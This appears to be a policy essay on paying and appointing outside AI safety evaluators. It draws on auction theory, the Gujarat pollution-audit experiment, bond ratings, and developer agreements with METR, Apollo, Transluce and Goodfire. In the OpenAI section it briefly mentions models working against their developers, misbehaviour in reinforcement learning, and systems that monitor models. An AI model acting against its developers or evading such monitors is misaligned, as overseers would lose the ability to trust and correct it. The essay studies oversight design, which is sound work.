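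Suppose a buyer scores each offer at $300,000 times the promised detection rate, minus the fee. Ash offers 0.9 for $200,000 and scores $70,000. Birch offers 0.4 for $80,000 and scores $40,000, so Ash wins. But if nobody can check the promise, Birch can falsely promise 0.9 for $80,000, score $190,000 and win. The scoring auction then works like an auction on price alone.

Buyers therefore score things they can see, such as staff numbers, qualifications and days of work. Even a tender that gives quality most of the marks, as PSAA's did in 2022, can reward only the quality that appears in the bids. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that an evaluator chosen this way will supply the things that were scored and may neglect other parts of the work. If buyers scored evaluators on how many planted flaws they had found, the marks would better reflect the quality that buyers want.

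### Minimum standards

A minimum standard requires less information than a score, because the buyer or regulator only has to tell whether an evaluator is good enough. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) analyses such standards in a market like Akerlof's. A standard can help by removing the worst sellers, who lower the price for everyone else. But a profession that writes its own standard may set it too high, because established members gain from having fewer competitors.

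Both effects appear in an example. Thirty AI systems, each with one serious flaw, need testing. There are 100 potential evaluators on the usual schedule, each with time for one job. Buyers pay the lowest fee that attracts enough evaluators and would pay up to $300,000 for a detection rate of 1.

| Minimum detection rate | Evaluators who qualify | Systems tested | Fee | Average detection rate | Flaws found |
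|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | $30,000 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 30 | $70,000 | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | $100,000 | 0.85 | 25.5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | up to $270,000 | 0.90 | 18 |

A standard of 0.7 is best for the public. At 0.8, ten systems go untested, and buyers compete for the remaining evaluators. This competition may raise the fee to $270,000, the full value of an average evaluation to a buyer. An evaluator with a detection rate of 0.9 earns $10,000 above its reservation fee under the lower standard and as much as $180,000 above it under the higher one. It therefore has a strong financial incentive to argue for the higher standard, and could do so sincerely, because the average evaluation does improve.

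The standard also sets a lower limit on the fee, $70,000 for a minimum of 0.7, but only if the buyer needs an evaluation. If evaluation is voluntary, a developer that finds the fee too high can go without one.

In AI evaluation, the people best qualified to write a standard are mostly the established evaluators. For instance, Brundage and colleagues, some of whom are METR staff, demand expertise in four fields. That demand may well be justified, but a regulator should still ask how many evaluators a proposed standard would exclude and whether the rest could do all the work. A standard based on credentials could also exclude skilled red-teamers who have none.

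### Medicare's median price

A badly designed auction can also lead a buyer to set too low a price by accident. This happened when Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, began to auction contracts for home medical equipment such as oxygen machines and wheelchairs. The prices it had been paying, based largely on lists from the late 1980s, had become much too high. Auction prices replaced them in nine metropolitan areas in January 2011 and in 91 more in July 2013.

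Ji (2021), in *Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care?*, explains that Medicare ranked suppliers by their bids and accepted the lowest bidders until they could jointly supply as much as patients had been using. It then set the price for all of them at the median of the winning bids. If it needed 19 suppliers, the price was the tenth-lowest bid, so nine winners were offered less than they had bid. Winners could also turn the contract down once they knew the price.

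These two rules reward very low bids. Under most auction rules, a supplier that bids below its costs risks having to sell at a loss. Here it could bid almost nothing, secure a contract, and then decide whether to accept the price. Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman show that this strategy is rational. But if enough suppliers follow it, the median bid is also close to nothing.

In *The CMS Auction*, Merlob, Plott and Zhang tested Medicare's auction rules on students at two American universities. Each student had one unit to sell, at a randomly assigned cost, and a simulated government wanted to buy seven. With a conventional auction, where bids were binding and the price was the lowest losing bid, the government always got all seven units, on average at close to the competitive price. Under Medicare's rules, it got all seven in only 3 of 138 rounds and none in about one round in five. Average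 prices ranged from 33% to 70% of the competitive level, depending on the number of bidders, their experience and what they knew about each other's costs.

About a fifth of all bids under Medicare's rules were at the minimum. In one set of sessions, the share rose from 12% to 26% as the students gained experience. Minimum bids disappeared when the researchers charged a fee for bidding, which suggests that the students bid the minimum strategically, not out of spite.

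Changing only one of the two rules didn't fix the auction. When winners could still withdraw but the price was the lowest losing bid, the government got an average of 5.8 units. When the price was the median but bids were binding, it got all seven, but some sellers had to sell at a loss. Real suppliers could avoid such losses by not bidding.

Medicare's real auctions did less damage than the laboratory version. Ji compared areas with and without auctions from 2009 to 2015 and found that the auctions cut prices by 45% and the share of patients using the equipment by 11%. The patients who went without were not healthier than the others, and people leaving hospital waited longer for the equipment they needed. Using the suppliers' actual bids, Ji estimated that prices were on average 6% below the level at which supply would have met demand. A standard auction could have saved 43% without a shortage,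 so Medicare's auctions caused the shortage for very little extra saving.

Other evidence points to milder effects. In *Getting the Price Right?*, Ding, Duggan and Starc (2025) found almost the same fall in price for sleep apnoea breathing devices, but only a 4.3% fall in quantity. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Medicare Durable Medical Equipment* (2013) that early evaluations suggested no harm to patients' access or equipment quality. When Medicare later cut its rates in areas without auctions, GAO, the US government's audit office, found no widespread problems with access in the first year, although the number of suppliers kept falling.

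These studies measure shortages more than quality, and a wheelchair is much easier to judge than an evaluation. If an AI developer or a public fund set its price at the median bid, the harm would be harder to see. Suppose evaluators with detection rates up to 0.4 win contracts with honest bids, and the median bid is $20,000. At that price, those with rates above 0.2 withdraw, and the average detection rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Medicare's patients noticed when no supplier would deliver an oxygen machine, but a buyer of evaluations would probably find another evaluator willing to work for $20,000 and not notice anything wrong.

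### Paying for quality the government can't see

Auctions, lotteries and standards operate before the work starts. A buyer can also make part of the payment depend on what happens afterwards. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants good outside evaluation of AI companies but can't tell good evaluators from poor ones.

In Bova et al.'s model, an evaluator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs it 1 unit of profit, which it can't recover from the companies it evaluates. An AI company sees its evaluator's choice and then decides whether to develop its system safely or skip precautions to get to market sooner. Bova et al. focus on cases in which society wants companies to develop safely, but companies do so only if a good evaluator is watching them.

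The government can add a payment *g*. The table shows the evaluator's profit in those cases, where *p* is the probability that a poor evaluator catches an unsafe company.

| Government's rule | Good evaluator (company is safe) | Poor evaluator (company is unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Flat payment | *g* − 1 | *g* |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | *gp* |
| Payment withdrawn after a missed failure | *g* − 1 | *gp*² |

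A flat payment raises every evaluator's profit by the same amount, so low-quality work is still more profitable. The payment could keep an evaluator in business, but it wouldn't give it a reason to invest in better work.

A bounty paid only for catching unsafe companies doesn't reward good evaluators. Companies behave when they see that an evaluator is good, so it catches nothing and earns no bounty to cover the cost of its quality. A bigger bounty doesn't help and can make things worse. If a poor evaluator catches one unsafe company in five, a bounty of 10 earns it 2 on average, while the good evaluator still loses the 1 it spends on quality.

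Bova et al. recommend paying every evaluator and withdrawing the payment if it turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. The good evaluator keeps its payment because its presence has made the company safe. Being good is more profitable when *g* − 1 > *gp*². If the extra cost of quality is *c* instead of 1, this becomes

*g* > *c*/(1 − *p*²)

For an extra cost of 1, the payment has to exceed 1 if poor evaluators catch nothing and 1.33 if they catch half of unsafe companies. This minimum rises with *p* because a poor evaluator that catches more unsafe companies keeps its payment more often. Ash's and Birch's reservation fees differ by $120,000 and Birch's detection rate is 0.4, so the payment would have to exceed about $143,000.

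The square is probably there because companies in the model compete in pairs, so a poor evaluator has to catch both to keep its payment. If it had only one company to catch, the condition would be *g* > *c*/(1 − *p*), and the payment at *p* = 0.5 would have to exceed 2.

Bova et al. also simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that copy whoever is doing well. With a payment of 1.2 and poor evaluators that catch nothing, many but not all evaluators became good. When companies had been safe for long enough, some evaluators stopped investing, and unsafe behaviour returned. Cutting the number of evaluators to 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of companies to 10 weakened the benefit, which matters because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Turning a fifth of the payment into a bounty eliminated the benefit.

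### What the model takes for granted

The case against bounties depends on developers being able to see how good their evaluator is. If premise 1 holds for developers too, they can't adjust their behaviour to the evaluator's quality. Suppose they are unsafe whoever evaluates them, good evaluators catch 60% of them, and poor ones catch none. With the paper's payoffs, a bounty then has to exceed 1.67 to make quality profitable, while the payment that the government withdraws has to exceed 2.78, so the bounty becomes the cheaper rule.

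Many of the flaws evaluators look for are accidents, which a good evaluator can't deter. A developer may not know, for example, that its model has a dangerous ability. Suppose 20% of systems have a serious flaw whatever the developer does. Ash, with a detection rate of 0.9, misses a flaw in 2% of its jobs, and Birch misses one in 12%. If the government withdraws the payment after every miss, Ash keeps it only 10 percentage points more often than Birch, so the payment has to exceed $1.2 million to make up for Ash's extra cost of $120,000.

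A bounty would need to be just as large, because Ash reports a flaw in 18% of its jobs and Birch in 8%. But the government can check a reported flaw at once, whereas it can withdraw a payment only if it learns what the evaluator missed. Technology companies already pay bounties for security flaws in their own software, and Bova et al. accept that these work well. They point out that such companies want to hear about the flaws and don't expect punishment for them. They fear that if a regulator were involved, evaluators paid per flaw would exaggerate their findings and antagonize developers.

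The most doubtful assumption is that missed failures come to light. Bova et al. say that their rule works only if the government itself monitors AI companies. Some failures are hard to hide, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet leaves no trace, and a developer that discovers one after release may keep quiet about it.

If a missed failure is discovered with probability *m*, a poor evaluator's chance of losing its payment is multiplied by *m*, and the condition in the original model becomes *g* > *c*/[*m*(1 − *p*²)]. The table shows the payment needed when the extra cost is 1.

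| Chance that a missed failure comes to light | Poor evaluator catches nothing | Poor evaluator catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.67 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.33 |
| 10% | 10 | 13.33 |

At 10%, the payment for Ash and Birch rises from $143,000 to about $1.4 million per job, even if a good evaluator deters every unsafe company. If the government holds the payment back for two years to see whether problems emerge, it is worth 17% less to the evaluator at a 10% interest rate, and a small firm may not survive the wait.

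A fine for each miss is cheaper for the government than a huge payment, and it can reverse the order in which evaluators leave. In the earlier case, 20% of systems have an accidental flaw. If every miss is discovered and costs the evaluator $1.3 million, the fine adds an average of $26,000 per job to Ash's reservation fee and $156,000 to Birch's, raising them to $226,000 and $236,000. A buyer that offers $230,000 then gets Ash and not Birch, although it still can't tell them apart.

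But an evaluator can't pay more than it has. If each firm owns only $500,000, a miss will bankrupt it, and the threat of the fine adds only $10,000 to Ash's reservation fee and $60,000 to Birch's. Birch is again much cheaper. If only a quarter of misses are discovered, the fine has to be $5.2 million to have the same effect as before. Bova et al. found that a large enough penalty removes poor evaluators except where risks are low, but they warn that good evaluators would also stay away if they expected to pay it often.

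The government could raise the chance of discovery by planting flaws itself. If it planted one in every job, Ash would miss 10% of the planted flaws and Birch 60%, and the government would know about every miss. A fine of $260,000 would then separate the two firms just as well as the $1.3 million fine did, and both could afford it.

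## Who appoints the evaluator and who pays

Fines, lotteries and scores change the terms on which a buyer hires an evaluator. A more drastic remedy is to have someone other than the company under examination choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. Under Premise 6, no such arrangement solves the problem. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in western India, where researchers changed how evaluators were appointed and paid for a random half of the factories.

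### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and waste water. The firm reports to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories that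 disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping many of the measurements.

Hundreds of factories were buying audits, and no single buyer had pushed this fee down. Most of the factories had no use for an accurate audit and wanted the cheapest report that would satisfy the regulator. A fee can therefore fall below the cost of good work without premise 3 if the buyers want only a certificate.

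The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 of them came under new rules and 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool, with money raised for the study, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever it reported. The researchers had estimated the cost of the measurements and added a small margin.
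- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

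The colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the factories under the old rules, but the results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the regulator's decisions. At those factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, made the largest cuts. This supports the assumption in Bova et al.'s model that companies take more care when they expect a good evaluator.

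About 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the new rules had changed which factories submitted one. But the two groups submitted audits at similar rates, and Duflo and colleagues took several steps to correct for any remaining difference.

Nine of 42 firms worked under both sets of rules in 2009, and 15 of 34 did in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This counts against premise 5. Underpaid auditors in Gujarat had stayed in the market and cut corners, and their work recovered within two years when the terms changed. Firms that were more honest may have left the market before 2009, but the experiment couldn't detect that.

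### What the higher fee contributed

In the experiment, work was much better under a centrally set fee of nearly twice the usual price. But the factories with the higher fee also had random assignment, back-checks and, later, accuracy pay, so the experiment measures only the combined effect. To isolate the effect of the fee, the researchers would have needed another group of factories with the same assignment and checks but the usual fee of 24,000 rupees.

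Duflo and colleagues' figures suggest that the higher fee alone gave auditors little reason to be honest. They estimate that an auditor who began taking real measurements would spend an extra 20,000 rupees on sampling and analysis and 6,000 on travel, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. On an average job, an auditor who stopped inventing readings was therefore 5,000 rupees worse off, while one who kept inventing them was 21,000 better off.

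The higher fee was probably still necessary. At the old average price, an auditor would have lost 16,000 rupees by auditing a textile factory honestly, and auditors who expected to be checked might have refused the work. At the new fee, more auditors applied than the programme could use. The fee meant auditors could afford to work honestly, and the other rules gave them a reason to do so.

Duflo and colleagues also regard the parts as complementary. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business unless auditors were assigned at random. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also have some evidence, though not from a randomized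 comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year improved reporting further.

### Why a higher fee can protect the wrong thing

In Klein and Leffler's theory, a generous fee protects quality because a careless firm risks losing profitable future business. But an evaluator appointed by the company it examines can also lose this business by reporting honestly.

Let *V* be the value of an evaluator's future business and *S* what it saves by working carelessly. Let *q* be the probability that careless work costs it that business, and *a* the probability that careful, honest work does. Careful work pays if

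(*q* − *a*) × *V* ≥ *S*

The table shows how valuable the future business must be if careless work saves $60,000 and has a 25% chance of ending the relationship.

| Chance that honest work loses the business | Future business needed for careful work |
|---|---|
| 0% | $240,000 |
| 5% | $300,000 |
| 15% | $600,000 |
| 20% | $1,200,000 |
| 25% or more | No amount is enough |

A law that set a minimum fee but let the developer choose the evaluator would raise *V* without changing *a*. The higher fee helps an evaluator whose client seldom punishes bad news. In the bottom row, a higher fee doesn't help, and above 25% it does harm, because a better-paid evaluator has more to lose by displeasing its client.

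In Gujarat, random assignment brought *a* close to zero and the back-checks raised *q*. A team could cover at most 15 factories a year. If it invented the readings at all 15, and each factory had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check would be about 96%.

AI evaluation would be harder to organise this way. Back-checks work less well where there is no fixed quantity to remeasure. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw might assign a biology specialist to test for deception. And a developer would have to trust its secrets to whichever evaluator was drawn. A regulator could keep a short list of vetted evaluators for each subject and draw from that. But there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so some lists might contain only one evaluator.

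### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P changed.

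When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once both charged issuers, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those expected to bring in higher fees or those with weaker credit.

Higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers can be more accurate, even if they look like an attempt to please new customers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that these agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors, and interpreted the higher ratings as consistent with better information. If so, payment by the examined party has a benefit to weigh against the conflict of interest, perhaps because a paying client cooperates more. An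 AI developer might similarly give an evaluator it chose more access to its systems than one a regulator imposed.

Investors aren't neutral payers either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research finding that paying investors' preferences biased ratings, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. Changing who pays changes whom the evaluator is tempted to please, so it matters whether the new payer wants an accurate evaluation.

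### Anthropic's three tiers

AI developers still choose their own evaluators, but they have begun to put the terms in writing. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

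METR is alone in the top tier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the six METR researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it can remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

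SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, SecureBio could find a flaw, tell Anthropic and be unable to tell anyone else. Its detection rate counts only the flaws it reports, so the rate may be higher for Anthropic than for the public. The prospect of promotion to a higher tier also gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes the decision.

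Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on appointment, because a regulator sends the examiner to the bank, whereas Anthropic picks its own evaluators. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI.

Payment varies even within Anthropic's scheme. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, citing the work's importance and urgency. Anthropic also said there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

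Accenture has other business with Anthropic, including a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, shouldn't have other significant commercial business with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, which should make it bolder than a firm of 20 people. But a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, which may be worth much more than the evaluation fee.

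### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is assessing four claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping monitor and debug training.

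The table compares the publication terms of four of the assessments at the two developers.

| Assessment | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise them in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
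| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

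According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope of METR's assessment is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depends on further agreement. METR had plenty of donors' money at the time, so this is a clear case of a developer using its control of access against an evaluator that didn't need its fee.

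Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The assessments are short (four months for Apollo's and six weeks for Transluce's first), and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. The researchers' dismissals may bias them, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew how such arrangements operate.

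METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI. ITPro's report of the agreements mentions no payment to Apollo or Goodfire. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion, so it does not seem to need the contract badly.

According to Stan Ventures, a second-hand source, OpenAI's general terms give outside testers either money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This rule protects an evaluator's fee for the current report but not its chance of another contract, which an evaluator that depends on repeat work will also consider.

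### Donors in place of clients

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so its money comes from donations and, to a small extent, from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR lists among its donors the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR also refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees, on conditions such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding. The stricter rule presumably costs METR money, because many people who worry about AI and can afford large gifts work at AI companies.

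Barnes also wrote that fundraising somewhat limited METR's recruitment, especially as pay at AI companies was soaring. METR's $71 million in new commitments should have eased that limit. At $500,000 per person a year, roughly the top of METR's advertised range, the money would pay 50 people for nearly three years, excluding computing and other costs. Because of donations, METR's ability to pay good people no longer depends on developers' fees.

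Donations can make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees, but they can also lower those fees. Suppose donors give the hypothetical firm Ash $150,000 towards each evaluation. Ash still needs $200,000 to do the job, so a developer now has to offer only $50,000. Ash stays in the market and does work of the same quality, but the donors' money has mostly replaced the developer's. A donor that wanted to fund additional evaluation could pay for investigations that no developer would have commissioned, such as a check on whether a company keeps its safety promises.

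A dominant donor can also become the single buyer. One donor's gifts can be large. *Support us*, from the AI research non-profit Epoch AI, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which had already given Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025. An organisation may find such a donor hard to replace, and the size of the grant limits what the organisation can pay its staff.

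A donor is probably a better single buyer than a developer, because it is more likely to want flaws found than to want a certificate. By the earlier calculations, a buyer with more at stake in quality chooses a higher fee. But a donor can't judge quality any better than a developer can, and may see only the redacted report. It may also prefer certain findings, as the investors who pay for ratings do. Donors who give because they fear AI might reward alarming findings, though false alarms should be easier to expose than missed flaws.

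Having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but it doesn't help much if the donors know one another, share the same worries and take the same advice. Philanthropy also doesn't help a red-teamer whom no foundation has heard of, who may be the kind of good evaluator that a low fee drives out.

### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, partly because they consider philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set standards for who qualifies as an evaluator, and rotate evaluators after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. The proposal resembles the Gujarat experiment because the fund would choose and pay the evaluators, but it includes neither random assignment nor back-checks.

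Their suggested levy of 0.05% of AI capital spending would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, based on the spending figures they used in 2025. They describe this as similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Because the levy is tied to capital spending, the fund would grow with AI development. But a developer that rents its computers would pay little unless the rules counted the rent.

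The levy fixes the fund's budget but not the fee per evaluation. Suppose a developer contributes $20 million. The fund could buy 100 evaluations at $200,000 each, enough for Ash. If the developer released more models and the fund needed 250 evaluations, it could pay only $80,000 each, enough for Birch but not Ash. The number of evaluations would look impressive, but their quality would have fallen without anyone deciding to lower it.

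A fund could avoid this by setting the fee at the cost of honest work plus a margin, as the Gujarat researchers did, and then buying as many evaluations as it could afford. It would have to update the fee regularly. If evaluators' pay rose by 20% a year, a fee that covered the full cost today would cover only 58% of it in three years.

The Gujarat pool ran for two years on money that researchers had raised for a study, so nobody had to justify a generous fee to the people paying for it. The councils themselves funded PSAA, which let its fees fall too low. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal sets no minimum fee to stop their fund from doing the same.

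The fund would also need a secure income. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked its evaluations could stop paying, which would cut the budget by a fifth if there were five equal contributors. A levy required by law would be harder to avoid, but a government would then decide its size.

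### Licences in California

Some American lawmakers prefer to license evaluators without changing who pays them. In 2025 the policy non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

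California's governor signed two bills based on this idea in September 2026. One sets up a framework for such organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards this approach, and similar organisations are a key part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

CNBC's account of the California laws mentions no minimum fee. A state can use licences or a register to determine who may do evaluations, and can remove evaluators that do the work badly, which raises *q*. This alone doesn't stop developers from choosing their own evaluator. Fathom describes its framework as a marketplace, which suggests that developers would still choose among licensed evaluators and pay them. If so, a licensed evaluator known for harsh reports could still lose its clients.

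Like any minimum standard, a licence puts a floor under the fee only if developers have to buy an evaluation. That floor is $200,000 if only firms as thorough as Ash can get a licence, but $80,000 if Birch gets one too. In the second case, a developer that wants to save money can hire Birch instead of Ash with the state's approval.
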